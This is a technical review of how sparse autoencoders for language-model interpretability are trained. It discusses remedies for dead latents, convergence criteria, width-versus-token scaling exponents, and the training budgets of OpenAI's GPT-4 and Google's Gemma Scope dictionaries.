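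There is also evidence against treating latents that activate very rarely as useful. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on synthetic data with known features. In its sparsest SAEs, latents counted as dead still activated occasionally, though far less than once per window. The researchers took this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution. In Anthropic's first wide SAEs, from 2023, a large cluster of latents activated extremely rarely, had no obvious interpretation and had decoder directions indistinguishable from random ones. A longer window would therefore probably count some latents as live that aren't useful.

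Other definitions of a dead latent can give very different numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives an activation rate below 0.01% as an example threshold, and adds that the threshold should adapt to the case. In the 34-million dictionary, fewer than 300 latents are active per token, so the average live latent activates on less than 0.0026% of tokens, and at least 74% of the live latents would fall below that threshold. Dead shares from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same definition.

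### What a fit to the loss still gets right

Dead latents don't invalidate Anthropic's procedure, because a fit to the measured loss already includes their effect on that loss. If wide SAEs in the sweep lost half their latents, their losses were higher as a result, and the fitted optimum shifted accordingly. Compute also depends on nominal width, so the fit relates both loss and compute to the same measure of width. Someone using the same recipe on the same model, with a compute budget inside the swept range, can therefore get the right allocation from the fit without counting dead latents.

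The fitted width exponent combines the value of a working latent with the recipe's ability to keep latents working, so it doesn't measure the value of width in general. A new recipe changes only the second of these. A remedy for dead latents is therefore likely to make the old exponents inaccurate, and added width will probably look more valuable than before. Exponents from one lab are also unlikely to hold at another, since the recipes differ at least as much as the language models do.

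### Resampling and ghost gradients

The oldest remedy for dead latents is resampling. Several times during training, researchers find the dead latents and give each one new weights based on inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, so that it restarts in a direction where it can reduce error. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in each of their ReLU baseline runs on GPT-2 small, and the baselines ended with about as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. Anthropic had less success at scale. In January 2024 it reported that the share of dead latents rose with width, and that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% of their latents dead even with resampling.

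Anthropic proposed ghost gradients as a replacement, which act on every training step:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ and its MSE.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, which here means those silent for 2 million tokens. Use an exponential function in place of the ReLU, because it always gives a positive activation and a usable gradient.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of the error vector.
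4. Compute the MSE between that output and the error vector.
5. Rescale this second MSE to the size of the first and add it to the loss.

The extra term pushes dead latents towards explaining what the live ones miss. Because their output has a smaller norm than the error it has to match, the gradient tends to raise their activations until they fire again. Anthropic often ended up with no dead latents. At equal numbers of live latents, SAEs trained with this term did as well as or better than those trained with resampling.

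Ghost gradients roughly doubled the training compute, so an SAE of width $n$ with them took about as much compute as one of width $2n$ without them. Anthropic justified the method by arguing that the narrower SAE ends up with more live latents, but only if more than half the latents in the wider one die. This assumes that all live latents are equally useful.

Ghost gradients soon looked less useful. In February, Anthropic found a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer language models but made little difference on larger ones. By March, after other changes and bug fixes, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier interventions, and it added a notice to its posts on ghost gradients that its views had changed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team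 tried to replicate the method and found that it did worse than resampling. Multiplying the extra loss by the proportion of dead latents made the method competitive, but the team kept resampling as its default.

### Matching the encoder to the decoder

A remedy that takes less compute is to change how the weights are initialized. The researchers draw random decoder directions and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose, so that row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ points in the same direction as column $i$ of $W_{dec}$. Each latent then starts by activating on inputs that already point along the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Its first contributions tend to reduce the error, so gradient updates tend to preserve it. With independent random weights, a latent's encoder and decoder directions are unrelated, so its early activations are mostly noise that training suppresses. The two matrices can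 diverge during training.

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe used this initialisation and raised the L1 coefficient from zero to its final value over the first 5% of steps, which gives latents time to find a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. Because so few latents died, the team dropped resampling and ghost gradients. Google DeepMind later used a similar approach at large scale. According to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), its Gemma Scope SAEs have no auxiliary loss for dead latents and combine the matched initialisation with a gradual increase in both the learning rate and the sparsity penalty.

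### OpenAI's auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues used the matched initialisation together with an auxiliary loss, AuxK, that resembles ghost gradients but costs much less. During training they flag a latent as dead once it has been silent for 10 million tokens. On each token they take the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ left by the main SAE, pick the $k_{aux}$ dead latents with the highest scores, and use those to build a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error. The full loss is

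$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha_{aux}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

with $\alpha_{aux}$ typically 1/32 and $k_{aux}$ a power of two near half the length of the activation vector, such as 512. The dead latents' scores are already available from the main pass through the encoder. That pass dominates the cost of a TopK SAE, so AuxK adds only about 10% to the compute. By the equal-compute argument above, it pays for itself once a run without it would lose more than about 9% of its latents, against 50% for ghost gradients.

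They tested the two remedies separately and together on GPT-2 small, with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. With neither remedy, up to 90% of latents died and reconstruction was substantially worse. They attribute most of the improvement to the combination. In their largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

OpenAI's dictionary had about 15 million live latents, over a quarter more than the 11.7 million in Anthropic's, which was twice as wide. The comparison is rough because the language models and sparsity rules differ. But both groups used the 10-million-token definition of a dead latent, and the gap is much too large to be explained by small differences in counting.

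The 10-million-token window also causes a problem for AuxK. A working latent that activates less often than once per window will keep getting flagged as dead, and the auxiliary loss will then push it to reconstruct the current errors. Gao and colleagues describe one activation per 10 million tokens as, in some sense, the minimum frequency for a latent in their SAEs, although the auxiliary loss's small coefficient may let some go lower. AuxK is meant to save capacity, but it may therefore limit how rare a feature the SAE can represent.

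### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

The January 2025 recipe from Anthropic includes two further measures. The first is its small penalty on inactive latents, the pre-activation loss, which uses each latent's learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_P = \lambda_P \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(\theta_i - a_i)\,\|W_{dec,i}\|_2$$

The loss's name suggests that $a_i$ is the latent's score before the threshold, although Anthropic's formula uses the symbol for the activation there. The penalty grows as the score falls further below the threshold, so it steadily pushes a silent latent's score upwards. The coefficient $\lambda_P$ is only $3 \times 10^{-6}$, while the main sparsity coefficient is around 10 or 20. It has to be tiny because the penalty acts on nearly every token, whereas the other terms affect a latent only on the rare tokens where it activates.

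As a second measure, the team uses a sample of data before training to set each latent's encoder offset so that the latent activates on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of tokens, where $n$ is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are then active on each token at any width. In a 34-million-latent SAE, each latent would start by activating about 3,000 times per 10 million tokens, so none would begin the run dead. The sparsity penalty then rises from zero throughout training, and the number of active latents falls from 10,000 as it does.

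Anthropic thought the offsets were important for avoiding dead latents, but it hadn't extensively tested the parts of the recipe separately. It also didn't report the share of dead latents at any particular width, so this recipe can't be compared with the 65% or the 7%.

### Dead latents at large widths since 2025

Later work suggests that the share of dead latents depends heavily on the activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs with identical architecture, hyperparameters and auxiliary losses, and reports almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. The paper traces the difference to a few entries of the activation vector whose average is large compared with how much they vary. These entries add a nearly constant offset to every input. Latents that point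 against the offset start with low scores on every token, so the problem can be seen before training begins. A 1% dead share on one model is therefore a poor guide to the share on another model, or even on another layer of the same one.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tests width more directly. On one layer of the language model Qwen3-8B, with 50 million training tokens and $k = 80$, widening the SAE from about 16,000 to 49,000 latents raised the dead share from 77.4% to 89.4%. Tripling the width gave only 1.4 times as many live latents, a slope of 0.31, well below the 0.70 for Claude. An SAE with 16,000 latents had only 28.2% dead when its encoder scored latents by the angle between their direction and the input, ignoring the input's length. To match its reconstruction, the standard SAE needed three times the width and three times the $k$. The slope evidently varies a lot between settings,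 and 50 million tokens is a short run.

*Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the SAE's weights during training to keep latents from dying. It reports almost no dead latents without resampling or auxiliary losses, compared with about 20% for a standard ReLU SAE with 4,096 latents. Its widest SAEs have about 65,000 latents, a small fraction of the widths at which Anthropic found many dead latents.

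Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained SAEs with up to 1 million latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. These outputs effectively occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Random initial directions therefore point partly into dimensions the activations barely use, and in standard TopK SAEs with 1 million latents, 87% died. The team projected the initial decoder columns onto the directions in which the activations vary most and set the encoder to the decoder's transpose. They also replaced the Adam optimiser with SparseAdam, which updates only weights with a non-zero gradient, whereas Adam's momentum keeps moving a latent's weights after the latent stops activating. Together the two changes cut the dead share to below 1%. The new initialisation helped only marginally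 on activations that fill most of their space, so it might have done little for Claude's residual stream.

Wang and colleagues' scaling runs also suggest that live width is an imperfect measure of a dictionary. At the largest widths, the new initialisation alone left more dead latents than AuxK but had lower reconstruction error. AuxK had the highest loss for a given number of live latents, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the latents it revives contribute little to reconstruction. The correction factor of 0.7 for the Claude dictionaries assumes that a revived latent would reduce loss as much as one that survived unaided. If their result carries over to the residual stream, reducing the 34-million dictionary to 7% dead latents would nearly triple its live width but lower its loss by less than that increase implies.

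## OpenAI's dictionaries trained to convergence

OpenAI's dictionaries had few dead latents, thanks to AuxK and the matched initialisation, and TopK held L0 fixed. Gao and colleagues could therefore measure the effects of width and training length without two of the complications in Anthropic's sweeps. They tried two methods of deciding how long to train each SAE. Anthropic's method starts from the compute budget, and the other starts from the width. They argued that Anthropic's method is a doubtful way to train SAEs.

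### Two ways to set the number of tokens

The first method in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" finds L(C), the lowest MSE reachable with a given amount of compute, whether or not training has finished. A run can stop while its loss is still falling, because using the remaining compute on a wider SAE would lower the loss more.

The second result is L(N), the loss at convergence as a function of width N. For each width, OpenAI trains until the loss stops improving to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$, however much compute that takes, and measures the number of tokens used instead of choosing it in advance. The resulting loss bounds how well OpenAI's training method can reconstruct activations at that width.

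The paper doesn't give a value for $\varepsilon$ or specify whether the tolerance is a fixed amount of loss or a percentage. It also doesn't specify how many tokens a run could go without improving before it counted as converged.

### Whether a lower loss means better latents

Gao and colleagues call training SAEs to L(C) "arguably unprincipled" because the important product of an SAE is its latents, not its reconstructions. A wider dictionary has a looser information bottleneck, so its lower MSE is weaker evidence of better latents.

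A TopK SAE represents each activation vector with $k$ of its $n$ latents and a strength for each. With $k = 32$, identifying those latents takes about 522 bits in a dictionary of 1 million and about 586 bits in a dictionary of 4 million. Each doubling of the width adds another 32 bits per token, whether or not the new latents correspond to anything in the model. Some of the improvement in MSE from extra width may come from this larger code. If so, dividing compute based on MSE alone will tend to favor dictionaries that are too wide and training runs that are too short.

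Anthropic defends the loss because its low-loss dictionaries also tended to do well on other measures. Its L1 penalty doesn't remove the objection about the bottleneck, because it penalizes total activation, not the number of latents available. Templeton and colleagues concede that the loss is "only a proxy for what we actually care about". The two teams agree on the goal but disagree about whether the loss is a good enough guide for dividing compute.

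Some of OpenAI's results support Anthropic here. With $k$ fixed and only the width changing, MSE had a clean power-law relationship with how much the language model's predictions worsened when the reconstruction replaced the activations. The wider SAEs, which had lower MSE, also generally did better on OpenAI's other measures of latent quality. One is whether, for each of 61 simple classification tasks, any single latent can predict the answer, and another is how few output tokens change when a latent is switched off.

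However, these results compare converged dictionaries of different widths, while a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between a wide dictionary trained briefly and a narrow one trained for longer. Some evidence also favours longer training. The classification scores of three GPT-4 SAEs kept improving throughout training, although the loss had no term for classification.

Gao and colleagues don't recommend full convergence either. They write that one would ideally train to "some intermediate token budget between L(N) and L(C)", but they don't give a rule for choosing it.

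### How tokens to convergence grow with width

The number of tokens needed to reach convergence grew approximately as $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $n$ is the dictionary width. Doubling the width of a GPT-4 dictionary therefore takes about 1.6 times the tokens and 3.1 times the compute.

To compare this with Anthropic's result, the exponent has to be converted into growth with compute. If $T \propto n^{q}$, then $C \propto nT \propto n^{1+q}$, so

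$$n \propto C^{\frac{1}{1+q}}, \qquad T \propto C^{\frac{q}{1+q}}$$

With $q = 0.65$, width grows as $C^{0.61}$ and tokens as $C^{0.39}$. The table shows how much width and tokens grow with a hundred times the compute if every dictionary trains to convergence and, for comparison, if the number of tokens per latent stays constant.

| | Width exponent | Token exponent | Width | Tokens | Tokens per latent |
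|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small ($q = 0.6$) | 0.63 | 0.38 | ×17.8 | ×5.6 | ×0.32 |
| GPT-4 ($q = 0.65$) | 0.61 | 0.39 | ×16.3 | ×6.1 | ×0.38 |
| Constant tokens per latent ($q = 1$) | 0.50 | 0.50 | ×10 | ×10 | ×1 |

In OpenAI's results, as in Anthropic's, width grows faster than training tokens, even though OpenAI trained each dictionary to convergence and Anthropic didn't. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break at some width, because the number of tokens per latent would otherwise approach zero.

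The exponents are approximate. They are averages over several values of $k$, and the paper's appendix describes the individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the team tried only widely spaced learning rates and the number of tokens to convergence depends on the rate. If a fit covers a 32-fold range of widths and the token count at one end is wrong by a factor of 1.5, $q$ would shift by about 0.12. For GPT-4, $q$ could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.77, and the width exponent would fall from 0.65 to 0.56 across that range. Width would still grow faster than tokens, as it does for any $q$ below 1.

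A bigger uncertainty comes from the missing definition of $\varepsilon$. Take the additive formula for the loss, with a width term $A\,n^{-\alpha}$, a token term $B\,T^{-\beta}$ and a floor $E$. Suppose a run counts as converged when doubling its tokens would cut the loss above $E$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$:

$$B\,T^{-\beta}\,(1 - 2^{-\beta}) = \varepsilon\,\left(A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,T^{-\beta}\right)$$

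This keeps the two terms in a constant ratio, so $T \propto n^{\alpha/\beta}$. The compute-optimal path also keeps them in a constant ratio, so it has the same exponent. If OpenAI's tolerance was of this kind, $q = 0.65$ is also an estimate of $\alpha/\beta$, and the compute-optimal width grows as $C^{0.61}$. That would fit the trend in Anthropic's sweep.

If the tolerance was a fixed amount of loss, though, the width drops out of the condition, and the formula predicts the same number of tokens at every width. If it was a percentage of the total loss, including the floor, the exponent falls in between. In that case 0.65 would understate $\alpha/\beta$, and the compute-optimal number of tokens would grow faster than the number to convergence. The formula simplifies real training, but it shows that the exponent depends on the choice of tolerance as well as on the SAEs.

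### What convergence costs in loss

The same formula gives a rough idea of how far apart the two methods are. The next table compares dictionaries trained with the same compute, using the illustrative exponents from the Anthropic sweeps, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.3$. The first column shows how much further the loss above $E$ would fall if training continued to twice as many tokens.

| Improvement still available | Width relative to compute-optimal | Tokens relative to compute-optimal | Increase in loss above $E$ |
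|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% (compute-optimal) | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.30 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 2% | 0.03 | 31 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.007 | 140 | 70% |

With a 5% tolerance, the dictionary has less than a third of the compute-optimal width, and each latent gets about 11 times as many tokens, for 4% more loss. A researcher who thinks well-trained latents matter more than MSE could reasonably accept that trade. With a 1% tolerance, almost none of the width is left. The width reductions in these stricter rows are probably too large, because a power law in tokens never flattens, whereas the loss of an SAE trained at a constant learning rate does level off. Still, "converged" can describe a very wide range of budgets without a stated tolerance.

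### Learning rate, batch size and clipping

The largest learning rate at which an SAE still converged fell with dictionary width $n$ as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a dictionary four times as wide could be trained at only half the rate. If the number of steps a run needs is inversely proportional to its learning rate, this alone would make tokens to convergence grow as $n^{0.5}$. Most of the measured exponent of 0.6 or 0.65 may therefore come from the lower learning rate and not from a shortage of examples for each latent. Gao and colleagues don't draw this inference.

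The best learning rate for L(N) was about four times smaller than the best for L(C). This is likely because a high rate speeds up early progress but then keeps the weights moving around the solution, which matters little if the run stops early.

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 latents at different learning rates, and the runs took between 0.6 billion and 7.9 billion tokens to converge. At the width that took the most tokens, changing the learning rate alone moved the count between 2.0 and 7.9 billion. Under the $n^{0.65}$ rule, widening the dictionary about eightfold would produce the same change. A slightly wrong learning rate at one width can therefore easily distort the fitted exponent.

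For OpenAI's dictionaries trained to convergence, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule implies that the largest usable learning rate falls roughly as $C^{-0.3}$, where $C$ is training compute. Anthropic's best learning rate also fell with compute, but Anthropic didn't publish an exponent, so we can't tell how closely the two agree.

The compute-optimal result is harder to apply to another setup because it depends on batch size. OpenAI used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, to spread the work over many GPUs, while earlier work typically used 2,048 or 4,096. A billion tokens therefore gives about 7,600 updates, compared with 244,000 with batches of 4,096. Gao and colleagues found that batch size affected L(C) substantially but barely changed L(N) when the other hyperparameters were set properly. A converged run presumably has enough updates at either batch size, while a short run may not.

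Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, also substantially affected L(C) but not L(N). The team needed it on GPT-4 to keep training stable at high learning rates. The team also kept a running average of the weights in all experiments. Early in training, this average is generally worse than the current weights, so for L(C) the team used whichever had the lower validation loss.

L(N) is therefore more portable than L(C), and anyone using L(C) to divide a budget would need to measure it with their own batch size and optimiser settings. The result about batch size concerns the final loss, and the number of tokens needed to reach that loss could still vary with batch size. Earlier layers of GPT-2 small also needed noticeably more tokens to converge, and the best learning rate varied by up to a factor of two between locations in the model. The exponents of 0.6 and 0.65 come from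 a single layer of each model, three-quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five-sixths of the way through GPT-4.

### The compute law and its floor

On GPT-4 activations, Gao and colleagues fitted the lowest normalised MSE for each compute budget as

$$L(C) \approx 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The smallest SAEs were off this trend. Ten times the compute multiplies the second term by $10^{-0.084} = 0.82$, so it cuts the reducible part of the loss by about 18%. The total loss falls by less, roughly 12% to 14% over the range from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Halving the reducible part would take about 3,800 times the compute. If the law held all the way to $C = 1$, which is a very long extrapolation, an SAE trained with as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still leave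 about 15% of the variance unexplained.

The constant 0.09 is the irreducible loss. A similar constant appears in a second formula, which the team fitted to converged SAEs of different widths and different $k$. In the Gao and colleagues paper it is a sum of exponentials, which one can rewrite as

$$L(n, k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017 - 0.042 \ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

The second term doesn't depend on the width, so it is the floor. It falls from about 0.20 at $k = 32$ to about 0.16 at $k = 512$, staying well above 0.09 throughout that range. At least one of the two floors, and perhaps both, must be wrong as an estimate of what an arbitrarily large SAE would achieve. A floor fitted this way depends on the formula and on the range of the data.

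The width exponent in this formula is 0.16 at $k = 32$ and 0.25 at $k = 256$, so extra width helps more when more latents are active. If the token exponent stayed the same, a larger $k$ would shift the best split towards tokens. The width exponent also gives a rough check on the other results, because under the additive model the compute exponent is the width exponent divided by $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With $k = 32$ and $\alpha/\beta = 0.65$, that is 0.10, which is fairly close to the fitted 0.084 given that the two fits have different floors.

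Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the loss to have a floor. A language model's loss has one because no model can predict text perfectly, but a large enough SAE could in principle reconstruct any activation. They included the constant because it made both fits substantially better. They hypothesize that activations contain a range of components, from highly structured to nearly random noise, and that widening an SAE reduces the error on noise extremely slowly. They tested this by training SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 entries, the size of GPT-2 small's activations. The loss fell with width only as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on the real activations. Making the SAE ten times wider cuts the error by 9% on the Gaussian vectors and by 45% on the activations. Over the range of a typical sweep, a term that falls as slowly as the Gaussian error is hard to distinguish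 from a constant.

The floor in the additive formula is a constant, so it does not change the best split, but it does affect estimates of the exponents. At $k = 32$, the joint formula gives a total loss of 0.53 at 10,000 latents and 0.43 at 100,000. Fitting a pure power law to those two values would give a width exponent of 0.09, although the reducible part of the loss falls with an exponent of 0.16. *Cross-Layer TopK* fits unexplained variance without a floor and gets a width exponent of 0.16 for its transcoders, which it describes as of the same order as OpenAI's. Its widths cover only a factor of four, from 8,192 to 32,768, and a floor would be hard to detect over that range.

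At $k = 32$, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same MSE, and their MSE fell more slowly as width increased. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) finds that the geometry of a layer's activations affects both the rate at which loss falls with width and a proxy for the loss floor. To check whether uneven training caused this effect, the paper reports a controlled experiment in which every width has the same convergence rule and step limit, and the effect remains. It also warns that its exponents for an existing family of released SAEs depend on how long the developers trained each width. So researchers shouldn't expect the constants from one layer of GPT-4 to hold for another model.

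### What counts as converged

A loss tolerance is the most direct test of convergence, but other researchers can reproduce it only if they know the tolerance, the learning rate and the batch size. It also works best with a constant learning rate. Gao and colleagues used one after finding that several schedules that lowered the rate over time did not consistently reduce the number of tokens needed. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe reduces the rate to zero over the last 20% of training, so the researcher has to choose the length of the run in advance. The loss then flattens at the end partly because the weights have almost stopped changing.

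Whether the training data are new also matters. Koriagin and colleagues treat the number of unique activations and the total number of presentations as separate variables. A run that reuses a small set of activations may stop improving even though fresh activations would still lower the loss.

Many projects simply fix the number of steps. These three examples show how different the budgets can be:

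| | Latents | Training tokens | Steps | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default (2024) | 131,072 | 819 million | 200,000 | 6,250 |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | 65,536 | 500 million | 244,140 | 7,600 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 65,536 | 1 billion | 31,250 | 15,300 |

The last two have the same width, but one gets twice the tokens in about an eighth of the updates. *Size Doesn't Matter* otherwise follows OpenAI's recipe, except for its selection rule and how its encoder scores latents. In OpenAI's learning-rate sweep, the slowest width, presumably the one with 65,536 latents, never converged in fewer than 2 billion tokens. The language models differ, so the comparison is loose, but 500 million tokens is probably well short of convergence by OpenAI's standard. A fixed budget is easy to reproduce and keeps compute equal, which comparisons of SAE designs often need. But a design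 can score better because it learns faster, even if another would have produced a better dictionary with more training.

Another option is to wait for the number of dead latents to settle after its early spike, but a good recipe leaves almost none to count. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares five designs on the small language model Pythia-160M and, with about 32 latents active per token, finds an average of one dead latent or fewer in each. All five would look fully trained by this criterion, even though they differed a lot in other ways.

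One of those differences was whether two runs with different random seeds find the same latents. *Beyond SAEs* measures this with a score called MCC, among others. In the same setting, the ReLU SAE had the worst reconstruction, with an $R^2$ of 0.84, and the best MCC, at 0.82. MP-SAE had the best reconstruction, at 0.96, and the worst MCC, at 0.51. A TopK SAE was between them on both, with an $R^2$ of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.78. Low error evidently doesn't guarantee latents that another run would also find, which supports OpenAI's doubts about using MSE to judge latents. But these comparisons are between finished dictionaries of different designs, so they don't establish how many tokens a given design needs before its latents become stable.

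Using agreement between seeds as a stopping rule also requires at least two training runs. Comparing checkpoints from one run takes less compute, but a low learning rate would make latents look stable only because they move slowly. A sensible version would compare checkpoints whose token counts differ by a fixed factor, such as two, and report the learning rate with the result.

The best split between width and training tokens can also depend on the training objective, because a token budget that is enough for one objective may be too small for another. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained to preserve the language model's output. For the ordinary SAEs, 50,000 training samples (whole passages, not tokens) were clearly too few. The output-trained SAEs improved steadily as the number of samples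 rose, and runs of 800,000 samples took about 23 hours on one GPU.

None of these tests can be used to choose the width. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses "convergence" to mean that the number of features found levels off as the dictionary grows, which is relevant to width. On small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features, the count leveled off when the L1 penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising at every width tested because the SAE split single features into spurious smaller ones. With the strongest penalty, the features disappeared. A similar plateau in a language model would be a principled reason to stop adding latents and use the rest of the compute for training tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet gave no sign of one, as its 34-million-latent dictionary still lacked features for about 40% of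 the London boroughs.

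## Large dictionaries trained on limited tokens: GPT-4 and Gemma 2

Training a very wide dictionary to convergence can take more compute than even a large lab is willing to use. OpenAI stopped training its largest GPT-4 dictionary early for that reason. Google DeepMind trained hundreds of dictionaries on its Gemma 2 models, and the widest had 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. Both teams published enough detail to estimate roughly how far these dictionaries were from convergence, and there is some evidence of how the limited training hurt them.

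### OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. Its weights did not fit on one GPU, so they split them into 512 parts. They estimate that a naive implementation can be ten times slower at the largest scales. Compute limits ended the run before the dictionary converged. They plotted its best checkpoint alongside the converged dictionaries but could not include it in the L(N) series.

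In OpenAI's learning-rate sweep, the slowest width, presumably 65,536 latents, needed at least 2 billion tokens to converge. Scaling that up with the $n^{0.65}$ rule gives a little over 70 billion for 16 million latents, so the run would have stopped a bit over halfway to convergence. This estimate extrapolates a noisy exponent over a 250-fold range of widths. It would be four times larger if it started from another run in the same sweep, which took 7.9 billion tokens at a worse learning rate.

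OpenAI tested its dictionaries on 61 classification tasks, such as whether the person described in a text is alive. For each task, the team fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent and kept the lowest cross-entropy loss. A classifier that always answers 50% has a loss of 0.693. The best single entries of GPT-4's activation vector gave 0.600, and the dictionaries' latents had lower losses than that. In the 16-million-latent dictionary, the latents that do well on these tasks started developing only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through the run. Stopping there to save compute would have produced a dictionary with a respectable MSE but few of these latents.

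The comparison between widths is weaker evidence. The score uses only the best latent for each task, and a dictionary of 16 million latents has 128 times as many candidates as one of 128,000, so it would do somewhat better even if its typical latent were no better. Extra candidates can't explain the improvement during training at a fixed width, though. Gao and colleagues describe the measure as quite noisy, and it assumes the 61 tasks correspond to features GPT-4 represents. The classifier also uses each latent's value from before the TopK step, so a latent can do well on a task even if it is rarely active.

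When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the model's loss rose to that of a language model pretrained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss by the measure common in earlier work, which uses setting the activations to zero as its baseline. They object to that baseline because zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

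The 10% figure combines the effects of short training, limited width, the sparsity limit and the noise-like part of the activations, and no published run separates them. Gao and colleagues report that many activations of their latents, especially on GPT-4, were not yet clean examples of a single concept. They thought better techniques and greater scale, meaning both more latents and more training tokens, could fix this. More tokens from passages of the same length would not fix everything, because the passages were only 64 tokens long, which the team suspected was too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

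### Gemma Scope's token schedule

Google DeepMind spread its compute over many layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released dictionaries for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. They are JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, as in Anthropic's 2025 recipe, and they are trained with a penalty on the number of active latents. The project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

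The number of training tokens depended on width. The table also shows how many tokens each width would have needed if the narrowest dictionaries were trained just long enough to converge and OpenAI's rule for GPT-4 applied here.

| Width $n$ | Training tokens | Tokens per latent | Tokens under the $n^{0.65}$ rule | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 | 4 billion (assumed) | 100% |
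| 32,768 | 8 billion | 244,000 | 6.3 billion | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 122,000 | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 | 15 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 31,000 | 24 billion | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 15,000 | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 | 60 billion | 27% |

From the first row to the last, the tokens grow as $n^{0.33}$, about half the exponent OpenAI measured. Lieberum and colleagues give no reason for this schedule when they describe their training data, but their account of the infrastructure suggests that storage was a major factor. They saved activations to disk because keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically cost at least ten times less than regenerating them with the language model. Storing 8 billion activation vectors from one location in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes (TiB), and storing that many from every location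 in the 2B and 9B models takes about 17 pebibytes (PiB).

Once the activations for a layer were on disk, every dictionary trained on that layer could use them. Raising the budget to 16 billion tokens everywhere would have doubled the 17 PiB of stored activations. Google trained the million-latent dictionaries at only three layers of each model, where the extra 8 billion tokens took about half a pebibyte in total. The storage requirement would explain why the five middle widths all got 8 billion tokens, though this is an inference from the published numbers.

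Training compute also mattered. A dictionary with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, or about a day for 8 billion tokens. If time per batch grows in proportion to the number of latents, a dictionary with a million latents would take about 16 days on 16 billion tokens and about two months on 60 billion, for each layer and sparsity level. Google trained some of its widest dictionaries on newer chips, so the actual times were probably shorter.

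Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). The same calculation would apply to its dictionaries.

### How far short the widest Gemma dictionaries fell

The 60 billion in the last row comes from *The Geometric Wall*, which used the released Gemma Scope dictionaries to study how scaling differs between layers. A million latents is 64 times 16,384, and $64^{0.65}$ is about 15, so the token budget grows from 4 billion to about 60 billion. Google used 16 billion, roughly a quarter of that. By the same rule, the dictionaries with 524,288 latents fell even further short.

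The estimate assumes that the narrowest dictionaries had just converged after 4 billion tokens. If they had converged after 2 billion, the token budget for a million latents would halve to 30 billion. If they were still improving at 4 billion, the budget would exceed 60 billion.

It also assumes that an exponent from one layer of GPT-4, measured on TopK dictionaries, holds for JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2. The plausible error in the GPT-4 fit alone gives a range from 36 billion tokens (exponent 0.53) to 98 billion (exponent 0.77). The exponent may also not transfer because OpenAI lowered the learning rate for wider dictionaries, which may account for much of the exponent. Google used the same learning rate, $7 \times 10^{-5}$, at every width. Its tokens to convergence might therefore grow more slowly with width than OpenAI's, and its narrow dictionaries might have converged more slowly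 than they needed to.

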